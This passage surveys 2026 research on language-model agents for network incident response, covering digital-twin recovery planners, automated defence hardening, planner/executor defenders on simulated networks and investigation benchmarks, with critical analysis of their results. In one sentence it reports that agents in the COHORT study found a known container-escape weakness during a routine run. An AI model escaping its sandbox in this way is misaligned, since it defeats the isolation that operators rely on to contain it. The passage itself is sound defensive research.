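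On 25 recorded incidents, the planner needed an average of 12.02 actions, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next best. The earlier lookahead planner needed 13.46 when Gemini 2.5 Pro also needed 16.21, so the new planner seems to need about 11 per cent fewer actions than the earlier one. Removing abstention raised the share of hallucinated actions from 2 to 6 per cent, and removing both lookahead and feedback raised the number of actions to 21.

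The planner requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. The feedback explained in words why an action would or would not work. The paper does not specify who or what wrote these explanations, and it does not describe giving the frontier models similar help. Some of the planner's advantage may therefore come from reliable feedback, which a security team would have to supply itself.

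### Choosing a server, then testing the commands

Both of these planners keep one recovery state for the whole incident, even if it involves several machines. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, divide the state into two levels:

| Level | What it records | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Whether each server is safe or compromised | When a server completes its recovery or the attack spreads to another one |
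| Server | Which of the six stages are complete on that server | When a response action completes a stage |

At the network level, a rollout planner decides which server to recover first by simulating what would follow from each option. It needs a map of how the attack could spread. To make one, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model reads the incident ten times, and the program keeps the attack techniques that appear in more than half of the answers. The program then tries these techniques repeatedly on the links between servers in a digital twin and records how often they succeed. This produces an attack graph with a probability on every link.

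The planner samples possible states of the network from the model's estimate of which servers are compromised. It simulates several recovery orders on the graph and picks the one with the best average score, where delaying the recovery of important servers lowers the score. In the paper's example, a server that connects two compromised parts of the network is recovered first, because this makes it harder for the attack to spread.

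Another fine-tuned version of the model then proposes response actions for that server and simulates the rest of its recovery. The program runs the actions in the twin and scores each one by how long it takes. An action that fails there is scored as taking infinite time, so the planner rejects it even if it did well in the model's own simulation. After each chosen action, the model reads the result from the twin and updates its estimate of the server's state.

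Gao and colleagues tested the system on five servers running in containers. One provided remote login, one shared files, one ran a web service with the Shellshock flaw, and two were ordinary web servers. The three attacks compromised three, four and five servers respectively, starting with weak passwords and ending with commands injected through a diagnostic page. Four of the six baselines were the frontier models Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two were the response agents IRCopilot and LLM-IR (the earlier lookahead planner).

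The new system recovered the network in about 90 per cent of runs, compared with less than 75 per cent for the frontier models and between 50 and 65 per cent for the two agents. On average, the new system took 15.1 per cent less time to carry out its actions than the frontier models, and its recovery rate was 33.6 per cent higher. The frontier models therefore recovered the network in about 67 per cent of runs if the 33.6 per cent is a relative increase, or about 56 per cent if it means percentage points.

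In that comparison, the new planner chose the recovery order for every system. When IRCopilot and LLM-IR chose their own order, their recoveries took more than twice as long as the new system's, so recovery time evidently depends on where a system starts as well as on how good its commands are.

The reported times leave out planning, the model's running time and the tests in the twin. The recovery rate was also measured on the same twin that had rejected bad commands during planning, so commands that had already worked there were likely to work again. The experiment shows that testing removes many bad commands, but not how many of the remaining commands would fail on a real network that differs from its copy.

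### Replaying the attack to check the diagnosis

Gao and colleagues list wrong guesses about the attack as a limitation because they make the attack graph inaccurate. Their model's predictions of privilege escalation, for example, were correct only 38 per cent of the time. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, addresses this by replaying the guessed attack in the twin. If the replay affects different machines or raises different alerts from the real incident, the model receives the differences and revises its guess once.

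The follow-up used a network of about 33 components and three attacks. Replay raised the average share of attack actions that the model identified from 50 to 60 per cent for the novice attack and from 76 to 87 per cent for the experienced one. The model found every action in the expert attack even without replay. Most of the improvement in the experienced attack came from one flaw that gives an attacker administrator rights, which the model detected 15 per cent of the time without replay and 65 per cent with it.

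The table compares the system with whichever of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best recovery rate on each attack:

| Attack | System | Planning, minutes | Execution, seconds | Successful recoveries, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | New system | 79.8 | 43.5 | 90 |
| Novice | GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 66.7 | 72 |
| Experienced | New system | 102.9 | 137.9 | 88 |
| Experienced | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.9 | 151.6 | 67 |
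| Expert | New system | 106.7 | 144.4 | 86 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.4 | 145.0 | 60 |

On the novice attack, the new system took 23 seconds less to execute its response but 51 minutes longer to plan it. Its main advantage is that its recoveries succeed more often. As with the lookahead planner, someone would have to isolate the affected machines before waiting for a plan.

The tests in the twin are also more thorough than before. For every action, a second language model writes the recovery commands and commands to verify the result, and the action counts only if it produces the intended change. But the same model writes both sets of commands, so if it misinterprets the task, its check could pass an incorrect action.

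### Treating servers as independent

Both twin systems simplify their estimates by treating the servers as independent. With five servers, each with one value at the network level and six of its own, there are up to 2³⁵ combined states, or about 34 billion. Assuming independence lets the defender describe its uncertainty with 35 probabilities instead of one for every combination.

Real compromises are often linked. Suppose one stolen password opens two servers, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the attacker has used it on both. Otherwise, both are safe. A planner that assumes independence gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25 per cent. Half its simulations then start with exactly one compromised server, which is impossible here. The planner may also find the attacker on one server and fail to infer that the other is compromised.

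In the five-server system, the attack graph partly makes up for this assumption, because it models how the attack spreads between servers. The assumption affects the starting estimate, which wasn't always accurate anyway. In the attack on three servers, the model gave each of the two web servers a 58 per cent chance of being safe, although the attacker had only probed them.

The planner for the larger network makes the stronger assumption that a safe machine stays safe and that nothing happens to the other machines while the defender recovers one of them. An attacker who is still active would keep attacking during the recovery and during the 80 to 107 minutes of planning. Gao and colleagues do not test this case.

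### Testing defences by repeating the attack

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the network to harden it against an attack already observed. One language-model agent suggests a defence, a second carries it out with device commands, and a third reviews the resulting configuration and can send it back for revision. Caldera, a tool that automates attacks, then repeats the original attack. The copies contain real firewall and router software, with Linux containers in place of computers.

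A defence succeeds if the attacker completes a smaller share of the attack's steps and the network still passes two connectivity checks. The researchers tried 1,782 defences on three networks against four attacks, all with GPT-5.4 mini:

| Design | Successful defences, per cent | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in all roles | 10.7 | $0.09 | 60 seconds |
| Separate agents, no revision after criticism | 38.6 | $0.22 | 96 seconds |
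| Separate agents with revision | 46.7 | $0.47 | 124 seconds |

The full system cost about $1.01 per successful defence and the single agent about $0.84, so the extra agents mainly reduced time and failed attempts. The standard for success was fairly low, because a defence only had to disrupt one step of the attack. Combining successful defences lowered the attack's step success rate by about 52 percentage points, with no further drop after the fourth defence.

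The failures are good evidence for testing responses on a copy of the network. Restricting programs and permissions on individual machines succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time, but filtering traffic at network devices succeeded only 5.8 per cent of the time. Most of the failed filters were on a device that the attack traffic never crossed, or came after another rule that had already let the traffic through, even though they looked correct and followed good practice. The critic could not detect these problems by reading the commands. A planner that only predicts the effects of its actions would probably have approved the filters too.

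Replay does not test a defence against an attacker who adapts. Frydman and colleagues keep the attack fixed so that any change in the result comes from the defence. Even then, some defences failed because they disabled one program when the attack could use another. A human attacker would look for such alternatives, so the defences would probably succeed less often against one. The researchers leave deployment to engineers, who review each defence first.

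### The cost of an accurate copy

All these tests depend on having a good copy of the network before or soon after an attack begins. Gao and colleagues suggest copying cloud systems from snapshots, which would be relatively easy. Other networks are harder to copy. Frydman and colleagues assume that the organisation already has a copy, perhaps a staging environment where it tests changes, and describe building one automatically as an open problem. They left out Windows machines because they need much more computing power, and did not model normal traffic levels or changes to the real network after the copy was made.

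*Aether* (2026), a study of network testing, describes a trade-off between accuracy and scale. Emulation reproduces the quirks of particular manufacturers' equipment, but it needs far more computing power and time than simpler models and still leaves out some hardware behaviour. *An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) reproduces communication between a hospital's computers and its building and medical equipment, but not the exact timing of industrial controllers, sensor noise or the behaviour of manufacturers' firmware. A response that works in this copy could therefore still disrupt a physical device.

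An imperfect copy can still be useful. *CSLE* (2026), the platform behind the 33-component network, combines a digital twin with faster simulation. In four security tasks, this narrowed the gap between how trained defenders performed in simulation and in practice. The copy also needs protection because it runs real attacks. During one routine run, Frydman and colleagues' agents found a known weakness that lets a program escape from its container, and the researchers now consider strict isolation essential.

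### What a copy misses about users

A copy of the network does not include the people who use it, so testing a response there can miss disruption to their work. Frydman and colleagues check that one computer can still reach another and open a web page. A firewall rule that cut off the payroll database would pass both checks. The response planners measure how long commands take and whether the server recovers, but not how much work stops in the meantime.

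Few test networks fill this gap. *PHASE* (2025), which studies simulated human activity, cites a survey in which only about 8 per cent of cyber ranges, or practice networks, prioritised realistic traffic. It also criticises the practice of assuming that simulated users behave like people without comparing them with real data. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) goes further than most, with an eight-machine network whose scripted users work and pause in patterns drawn from real companies. If the defender isolates or restarts a machine that these users need, their work fails and raises new alerts, which lower the defender's reward.

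Having users on the network changes which defender looks best. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested trained policies and a set of hand-written rules on 37 virtual machines, where automated users did office work during a two-hour attack. The defenders could isolate machines or shut them down. The hand-written rules blocked the attacker effectively but caused a lot of disruption because they responded to every alert. One trained policy consistently did better than the rules. Five people with experience in log analysis scored best overall and handled false alarms better than any of the automated defenders.

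## A planner and an executor on networks of three sizes

One of the digital-twin systems chose which server to recover before it chose any commands, which is a simple form of goal-based planning. Researchers have made goals explicit in network defence either by writing the goal as a logical condition that the defender has to make true, or by naming a part of the network that the defender should protect for the next few steps.

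### Goals written as conditions

Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, took the first approach. The team, from the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency, wrote goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language for describing problems to automatic planners. Each goal is either true or false at the end of an episode, and a metric measures the price of reaching it. In words, the most demanding of their 43 pairs is:

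- **Goal:** no real machine is compromised, and the attacker has declared victory.
- **Metric:** minimise the share of steps on which the defender intervenes, plus the share of network services' events that go wrong.

When an attacker is active, the defender can meet this goal only by deception. The defender has to lead the attacker into a network of decoys and let it believe it has reached a real target. Shutting the attacker out is not enough, because the attacker then does not declare victory.

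The program turns each pair into a reward between 0 and 1. If x is the value of the metric, the reward is

r = 1 / (2e^(x²)) + 0.5 if the goal is true

r = 1 / (2e^(x²)) if the goal is false

Suppose the defender intervenes on 20 per cent of steps and 30 per cent of service events are failures. Then x is 0.5, and the reward is 0.89 if the goal is true and 0.39 if it is false. The reward is above 0.5 exactly when the defender reaches its goal, so the formula ranks a successful deception that badly disrupts users above a failed one that does not disrupt them. The network's owner might disagree with that ranking.

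PDDL usually describes the effects of every action as well, so that a planner can work out a complete sequence in advance. Molina-Markham and colleagues considered this intractable for realistic networks, where the result of an action is uncertain and the defender cannot see everything it depends on. They instead used the goals to train a PPO policy, without a language model. The policy started with the easiest goal, which only requires it to do something when an attacker is active. It then learned to use particular actions, to use them to prevent a compromise, and finally to deceive the attacker. Trained in this order, it reached an average reward of 0.75, with a real compromise in 10 per cent of episodes, but it made no progress when the order was reversed.

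The team also made the policy's input and output independent of network size. The input consists of counts, such as the number of failed connections since the last action. The actions are general instructions, such as isolating whichever host the intrusion detector has flagged, and a program translates them into commands for a particular machine. A network of 200 hosts would otherwise have about 3,000 possible actions, and learning stalled when the policy had to choose a target host itself.

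In tests on 200 hosts, a policy trained on varied tasks defended against a denial-of-service attack that was not in its training, and did better than a policy trained on that attack alone. However, training on a fixed task gave users better service when there was no attack. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, a white paper on British defence research, also reports that trained defenders could protect network layouts that were not in their training, so trained policies are not always tied to one network.

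### Dividing the decision in two

The agent that Doppalapudi and colleagues built chooses its own goals during the attack, whereas in the PDDL experiments the researchers chose the goal. Its planner picks a subnet (one section of the network) for five steps at a time, and its executor places a decoy there, isolates a host or does nothing. A trained policy or a frozen language model can fill either role.

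They tested it in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). According to Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, each move by the attacker generates a basic alert with the source, target, service and technique. Simulated detectors can then drop the alert, add noise or create a false one. The defender receives only what comes through the detectors, as it would from an organisation's monitoring system. In some earlier simulators, the defender read the true state of the network, so it had to act as a detector too.

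The attacker follows a script. It scans for machines, scans their ports, gathers more information, moves to another host, gains higher privileges and finally disrupts a server. In each phase, it uses a known technique that fits the target's operating system and one of its vulnerabilities.

The planner sees a summary of each subnet that gives the current number of alerts, past alerts, the trend and the number of decoys. The executor sees the current observation and the planner's choice. It can choose to wait, unlike the language models in the CAGE 4 study, which lost to trained policies.

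Suppose the planner sees alerts rising in the accounts department at step 20 and chooses that subnet. The executor works there until the end of step 24. If the attacker moves to the server subnet at step 21, the planner cannot respond until step 25. An attacker whose actions all succeed needs only six steps to complete the whole sequence, so a poor choice of subnet can last for most of an attack.

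The reward has four parts: the attacker's progress, successful defence, the cost of actions and unnecessary disruption. Its main values are:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Attacker scans for machines | −1 |
| Attacker scans ports | −2 |
| Attacker gathers information about a host | −5 |
| Attacker moves to another host | −10 |
| Attacker gains higher privileges | −20 |
| Attacker disrupts its target | −50 |
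| Defender catches the attacker | +10 |
| Defender diverts the attacker to a decoy or blocks its movement | +15 |
| Defender protects a critical asset | +25 |
| Defender isolates a host | −1, then −0.1 per step |
| Defender keeps a decoy running | −0.1 per step |
| Defender isolates a clean host | A further −10 |

The defender loses 88 points for each complete attack and 11 points each time it isolates a clean host, so eight such mistakes lose as many points as one complete attack. It also loses points at every step for its decoys and isolated hosts, up to a maximum of 1.5 points per step, which it reaches with 15 of them. Only the trained policies learned from this reward.

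### Results on 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts

Doppalapudi and colleagues compared three pairings of planner and executor. In the first, both were PPO policies, with a separate pair trained for each network. In the second, a language model planned and the trained PPO policy executed. In the third, the same language model did both. They tested six language models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, two of which, Foundation-Sec-8B and Trendyol-70B, specialise in security. All six ran at reduced precision on a single H100 graphics card.

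Each defender played 20 episodes of 100 steps. The compromise rate is the percentage of steps on which the attacker successfully moved to another host, and the impact rate is the percentage on which it disrupted its target. With 2,000 steps in all, a compromise rate of 1 per cent means 20 successful moves, or an average of one per episode. In the table, each pair of numbers gives compromise first and impact second, and lower is better:

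| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policies in both roles | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained executor | 5.45 / 10.25 | 14.75 / 5.15 | 11.15 / 9.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained executor | 6.00 / 3.65 | 13.35 / 3.85 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, trained executor | 4.35 / 0.25 | 11.35 / 2.70 | 10.75 / 8.40 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained executor | 4.80 / 3.50 | 10.45 / 2.25 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
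| Trendyol-70B, trained executor | 6.90 / 13.65 | 9.20 / 2.40 | 13.05 / 10.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained executor | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in both roles | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |
| Qwen3-8B in both roles | 7.10 / 3.80 | 6.95 / 3.90 | 4.60 / 2.95 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B in both roles | 6.35 / 0.15 | 10.20 / 3.20 | 1.85 / 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B in both roles | 2.10 / 0.60 | 2.25 / 0.25 | 1.15 / 0.10 |
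| Trendyol-70B in both roles | 1.30 / 0.05 | 8.70 / 2.80 | 14.45 / 11.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B in both roles | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

On the largest network, the trained planner and executor had a compromise rate of 17.95 per cent. Replacing only the planner with Llama-3.3-70B lowered the rate to 11.75 per cent. When Llama-3.3-70B did both jobs, the rate fell to 1.00 per cent and the attacker never disrupted its target in 20 episodes. With the same weights on all three networks, the model kept the rate between 1 and 1.4 per cent. Qwen3-32B performed almost as well with fewer than half as many parameters.

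The trained policies got worse as the network grew, even though each pair had trained on the network it defended. A language model has an advantage because it reads the observation as text, which can describe 15 hosts or 1,010 in the same terms. But this did not help every model. Llama-3.2-3B did poorly on all three networks, and Trendyol-70B did well only on the smallest.

### Planning without good execution

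The results did not support Doppalapudi and colleagues' expectation that using a language model to choose subnets might provide much of the benefit while the trained executor kept the system efficient. The task seems to suit a language model because the list of subnets is short, the choice calls for an overall view of the attack, and the model only has to answer every fifth step.

On the 15-host network, using Llama-3.3-70B as the planner raised the impact rate from 1.22 to 16.45 per cent, or from about one disruption per episode to about 16. Four of the other five language-model planners also raised it. When Llama-3.3-70B also chose the actions, the impact rate was only 0.10 per cent, so the model could defend this network. The problem was therefore in how its plans worked with the trained executor. The executor may have adapted to the trained planner's habits and responded badly to subnets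 chosen in an unfamiliar order, but this is a guess, because Doppalapudi and colleagues have not analysed the individual decisions.

On the 1,010-host network, replacing an 8-billion-parameter planner with one almost nine times larger made no difference to the results. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B produced identical figures as planners, including a defence rate (the percentage of steps on which the attacker's action failed or hit a decoy) of 25.00 per cent. The simulator used the same random seed for every defender, and the executor always took its highest-rated action, so identical behaviour would give identical results. Either the three planners chose the same subnets, or their choices differed without changing the outcome.

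The planners' apparent improvement on that network was also uneven. Compromise and impact were both lower than with the trained pair, but the defence rate was lower too, falling from 50.01 to 25.00 per cent. The attacker's actions succeeded more often overall, though fewer of them moved the attacker to new hosts or disrupted the target.

A plan to protect the right subnet achieves little if the executor isolates the wrong machine there or places a decoy when it should isolate a machine. Trained hierarchies have the same weakness. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), which describes the H-MARL defender from CAGE 4, warns that poorly trained lower-level policies can turn an otherwise ideal high-level choice into a bad one. A planner that learns from those results then becomes biased against the right choices. One version of H-MARL avoids this bias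 by using a fixed expert rule as its planner and training only the lower-level policies.

Replacing the trained executor with a language model can also weaken the defence. When Llama-3.2-3B took over execution on the largest network, compromise rose from 11.15 to 17.00 per cent and the defence rate fell to 2.20 per cent. When Foundation-Sec-8B took over on the smallest network, impact fell slightly but compromise rose from 4.35 to 6.35 per cent. A trained executor defends better than a weak language model but much worse than a strong one.

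Using a language model for execution also takes more computing. In a 100-step episode, a planner makes 20 decisions and an executor makes 100, so a language model that does both makes 120 decisions instead of 20. The study does not report how long these decisions took. The simulator waits for each answer, so slow answers did not hurt the agent's results, but a real attacker would keep going. Delay would therefore matter most in execution, which is also where the language model helps this agent most.

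### What security training added

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, the network equipment company, made Foundation-Sec-8B by training Llama 3.1-8B further on 5.1 billion tokens of security text. This raised the model's accuracy at matching vulnerabilities to the underlying type of weakness from 63 to 72 per cent, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence from 62.3 to 66.2 per cent. On two other security tests, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, and on a test of general knowledge it fell by 2.4 percentage points.

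None of these tests asked the model to defend a network. The model might know what kind of flaw an attacker has used without being able to choose between isolating a host and waiting. The original version was also not built to follow instructions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that was, which Cisco released in August 2025. Doppalapudi and colleagues cite only the report on the original and do not specify which version they ran. All replies from every model in their study had a valid format, but a correctly formatted reply can still contain a bad decision.

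As both planner and executor, Foundation-Sec-8B had a lower impact rate than Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size, on all three networks. Its compromise rate was lower on two of them, including the largest, where it was 1.85 per cent compared with 4.60 per cent for Qwen3-8B. These results do not isolate the effect of security training, because the two models come from different families and Qwen3-8B had its reasoning mode switched on for planning. A comparison with Llama 3.1-8B, the model Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B from, would have been more informative.

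Trendyol-70B, from the security team of a Turkish online retailer, shows the opposite pattern. It nearly matched Llama-3.3-70B on 15 hosts, with compromise of 1.30 per cent, so a test on that network alone would have shown little difference between the two models. Trendyol-70B's compromise then rose to 8.70 per cent on 100 hosts and 14.45 per cent on 1,010, and its impact rate rose from 0.05 to 11.60 per cent.

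Security training therefore did not make performance dependable as the network grew. Of the two specialised models, Foundation-Sec-8B did well on the largest network but Trendyol-70B's performance collapsed there, and nobody has established why. Trendyol-70B may have had trouble with longer observations, or its extra training may have weakened some general ability that the task needs. Foundation-Sec-8B did much worse on 100 hosts than on 1,010, so the number of hosts cannot be the only thing that made a network hard to defend.

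### The trained policies as a baseline

The trained pair was a weak opponent on the largest network, so the gap between it and Llama-3.3-70B is less decisive than it looks. When Llama-3.2-3B held both roles there, nearly 98 per cent of the attacker's actions succeeded, so the network was close to undefended, and the impact rate was 14.10 per cent. The trained pair had a much higher defence rate, yet its impact rate was slightly higher, at 15.20 per cent. By impact rate, which Doppalapudi and colleagues consider the most important measure, the trained policies offered no more protection than a defender that stopped almost nothing. The study has no result for a network without a defender, which would have made this clear, and does not report how long the policies trained.

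Doppalapudi and colleagues say they did not match the two kinds of defender for training data or computing power. They also trained the policies on one network at a time, although the documentation for ORNL's *Cyberwheel* describes a way to train a single policy on many networks, with settings for up to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 hosts. A comparison with such a policy would have been a better test of whether a language model transfers between network sizes more easily than a trained policy. So would a comparison with a policy that had the size-independent inputs and actions that Molina-Markham and colleagues used.

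A trained policy also depends heavily on its reward. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write different rewards for a decoy-placing defender on a 15-host Cyberwheel network. Some rewards represented an aggressive attacker and others a stealthy one, but the attacker followed the same rules throughout. The defender kept 95 per cent of episodes free of impact for 10 to 18 steps, depending on its training reward. Results from a single reward therefore give a poor idea of how well trained policies could do.

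A percentage calculated from 2,000 steps must be a multiple of 0.05. All the language models' rates are, but some of the trained pair's rates, such as 5.32 and 1.22, are not. Those rates must come from a different number of steps or a different averaging method, although the paper describes the same 20 episodes for every defender.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 359 successful moves against 20, but it matters more for the claim that Llama-3.3-70B keeps impact near zero. If the episodes are independent and the attacker would succeed in 14 per cent of them in the long run, there is about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no success in 20 episodes. Doppalapudi and colleagues also used only one random seed, so they cannot say how much the results would change with another set of attacks.

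### What the score leaves out

All three published rates measure how well the attacker does, and none measures harm to users. On the smallest network, a defender could isolate all 15 hosts in the first 15 steps, and the attacker could do nothing for the remaining 85. The defender would have excellent rates for compromise, impact and defence, even though no user could work. The reward penalises this, but the study doesn't report total rewards or how many hosts each defender isolated. On the largest network, the executor has time to isolate fewer than a tenth of the hosts, so Llama-3.3-70B must have chosen its targets reasonably well there, though it is unknown how many of its actions hit clean machines.

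The executor also has only three kinds of action. It cannot inspect a host, remove malware, restore a machine or reconnect one that it has isolated, although Cyberwheel has an action for restoring hosts. It can therefore contain an attack but not carry out the later stages of recovery. The study does not include a simple rule for comparison, such as isolating the host with the most advanced attack. Such a rule might also do well, because there are few actions to choose from and the observation includes an estimated attack stage for every host.

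The attacker always follows the same sequence and does not learn to avoid decoys or change its plan after losing a host. Cyberwheel can now train an attacker against the defender, but Doppalapudi and colleagues used only the scripted one. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), by researchers at Oak Ridge, calls for agents that adapt to different network sizes, layouts and attackers' strategies. Doppalapudi and colleagues vary the size but leave unfamiliar layouts and attackers for later work. They also do not report how often the detectors miss attacks or raise false alarms. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Cyberwheel results depend on such assumptions about detectors and on the scenario.

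For goal-based planning, the most important gap is that Doppalapudi and colleagues never combined a trained planner with a language-model executor, which they name as the next experiment. If that pair also kept compromise near 1 per cent, the executor would account for nearly all of the result, and the language model's choice of subnet would hardly matter. They also did not test a language model that picks actions across the whole network without choosing a subnet first. Llama-3.3-70B might have done just as well without a planner, or it might have failed to track the attack among 1,010 hosts. The experiment shows that a capable frozen model can defend these simulated networks, but not how much setting a goal contributed.

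## Tests of whether agents investigate incidents correctly

To isolate the right machine, a defender has to know which machines the attacker controls. In the simulators, a program prepares evidence of this for the defender. On a real network, the investigator has to work it out from logs, disk copies and traffic recordings, most of which show ordinary work. Four tests published in 2026 measure how well language-model agents do this.

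### From an attack to a graded finding

To build an investigation test, researchers need the evidence an attack left behind and a reliable account of what the attacker did. Companies rarely release data from real incidents, so most researchers stage the attack themselves. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, describe how a team at Amazon Web Services did this:

1. The team took 129 attack patterns from anonymised records of real incidents.
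2. For each pattern, a program built a similar cloud environment, with servers, storage and user permissions.
3. The program carried out the attack from a machine in another account, while Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, recorded the activity.
4. The program matched the attacker's actions to log entries to produce a list of expected findings. Security engineers added findings that require inference and removed any that the logs could not support.
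5. A language model wrote variations with different names, regions and techniques. The engineers rejected about 15 per cent of them.

The test has 794 cases, of which 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless events that look suspicious, such as an administrator's legitimate work. Some of the expected findings are already in the alert. The agent can reach the others, called novel findings, only by searching, so it gets no credit for them if it merely rewords the alert.

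*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABENCH, a test with 25 investigations from websites that train security analysts. Its 229 questions cover traffic recordings, memory dumps, malware and phishing emails. In a separate part, the agent sorts 135 alerts into real and false. The researchers rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, asking which address carried out a port scan reveals that there was a scan, so they asked whether there was evidence of one.

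In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the agent a copy of a server's disk after an attack. They attacked ten servers so that 30 to 40 per cent of the attacker's actions raised alerts and the rest left only files and changed settings. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares the cost of attack and defence. It uses BOTS v1 for defence and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, for attack. BOTS v1 is a public competition from the software company Splunk, with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection.

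| Test | Tested | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIABENCH investigations, March | 11 models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 81.7 per cent of answers correct on average, 8 of 25 investigations fully solved | Llama-3.1-8B: 7.0 per cent, none fully solved |
| SIR-Bench, April | Amazon's own agent | 97.1 per cent of attacks detected, 73.4 per cent of harmless alerts dismissed | No other agent tested |
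| SecRespond, July | 23 models | Claude Opus 4.7: 79.0 per cent for detection, 65.7 for planning | MiniMax M2.5: 52.4 for detection; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 31.5 for planning |
| BOTS v1, July | 16 models | Claude Opus 4.8: 93.9 per cent of points | GLM 4.7 Flash: 38.4 per cent |

All four tests start from an alert or a question. Kassianik and colleagues also mention the Cyber Defense Benchmark, another 2026 test, in which agents hunt for threats in raw Windows event logs.

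### A cryptocurrency miner, from evidence to score

In one SecRespond case, the attacker guesses the weak password of a Linux server's root account, which has full control of the machine, and installs a cryptocurrency miner. To keep access, which security specialists call persistence, the attacker adds a scheduled task, a system service and a command that runs whenever root opens a command shell. The attacker then clears the login log.

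The agent receives the disk copy and five alerts about the successful password attack, the miner, the scheduled task, a change to the programs that start automatically, and the miner's outgoing connection. The agent has to reconstruct the attack and write a repair plan.

Wang and colleagues divide the case into 23 checkpoints. For detection, a checkpoint is worth up to three points: one for finding the problem, one for citing specific evidence and one for linking it to the right cause. For planning, it is worth one point for a correct remedy and one for completeness, which includes checking that the remedy worked. Suppose an agent's report covers three of the problems like this:

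| Problem | What the agent reports | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | The file's location, its link to the password attack, and advice to stop and remove it | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Scheduled task | The exact entry, its purpose, how to remove it and how to confirm that it has gone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Shell start-up file | Nothing | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Detection = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 67 per cent

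Planning = (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 50 per cent

These scores look respectable, but the attacker's command will run again the next time an administrator logs in as root.

The real reports had similar gaps. Most models found the miner and identified the password attack, but many overlooked the start-up file. Almost none searched the whole server for other forms of persistence. Detection scores on this case ranged from 57.5 to 77.8 per cent, and planning scores from 21.5 to 83.3.

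### Missed intrusions

Agents follow alerts well but often don't investigate further. Wang and colleagues report an average detection score across all ten servers of 75.4 per cent for malicious files, processes and addresses, compared with 58.8 per cent for persistence. The agents did much better than a conventional scanner that compares the disk with known patterns, which scored 43.6 and 2.1 per cent respectively.

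In SIABENCH, the two best models answered at least 90 per cent of questions about the attacker's initial scanning but only 74 per cent of those about how the attacker avoided detection. Early mistakes also caused later ones. An agent that fails to extract a malicious document from a traffic recording cannot answer the questions about what the document does. An average investigation has about nine questions, so if Claude 4.5 Sonnet's errors were independent, it would fully solve about

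0.817⁹ × 25 ≈ 4 investigations

It solved eight, so its errors were concentrated in some of the investigations. Differences in difficulty would have the same effect.

Amazon's agent missed only 14 of 475 attacks, but it was much less successful at finding out what the attacker had done. Begimher and colleagues report that it made 41.9 per cent of the expected novel findings overall, but this equals the highest figure for any of the four categories of attack, and the lowest is 18.0 per cent. Weighting the categories by their number of attacks gives about 34 per cent, which would mean that the agent missed about two-thirds of the further evidence. A defender who knows only that an attack occurred may contain one machine and leave others compromised.

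### False accusations among 1,000 alerts

Amazon's agent also treated 85 of the 319 harmless alerts (26.6 per cent) as attacks, although the results for the separate categories imply about 100. The practical effect of this error rate depends on how many alerts are real. Begimher and colleagues made 40 per cent of their cases harmless and consider this close to what security teams see, whereas Jajodia and colleagues cite a study of analysts called *99% False Positives*.

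Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts a day and 10 of them are real:

- False accusations: 990 × 0.266 ≈ 264
- Real attacks flagged: 10 × 0.971 ≈ 9.7
- Share of accusations that are correct: 9.7 / (9.7 + 264) ≈ 3.5 per cent

About one in 28 of the agent's accusations would be correct. With the test's own mix of cases, 84 per cent would be correct, even though the agent's ability to tell attacks from harmless events would be the same.

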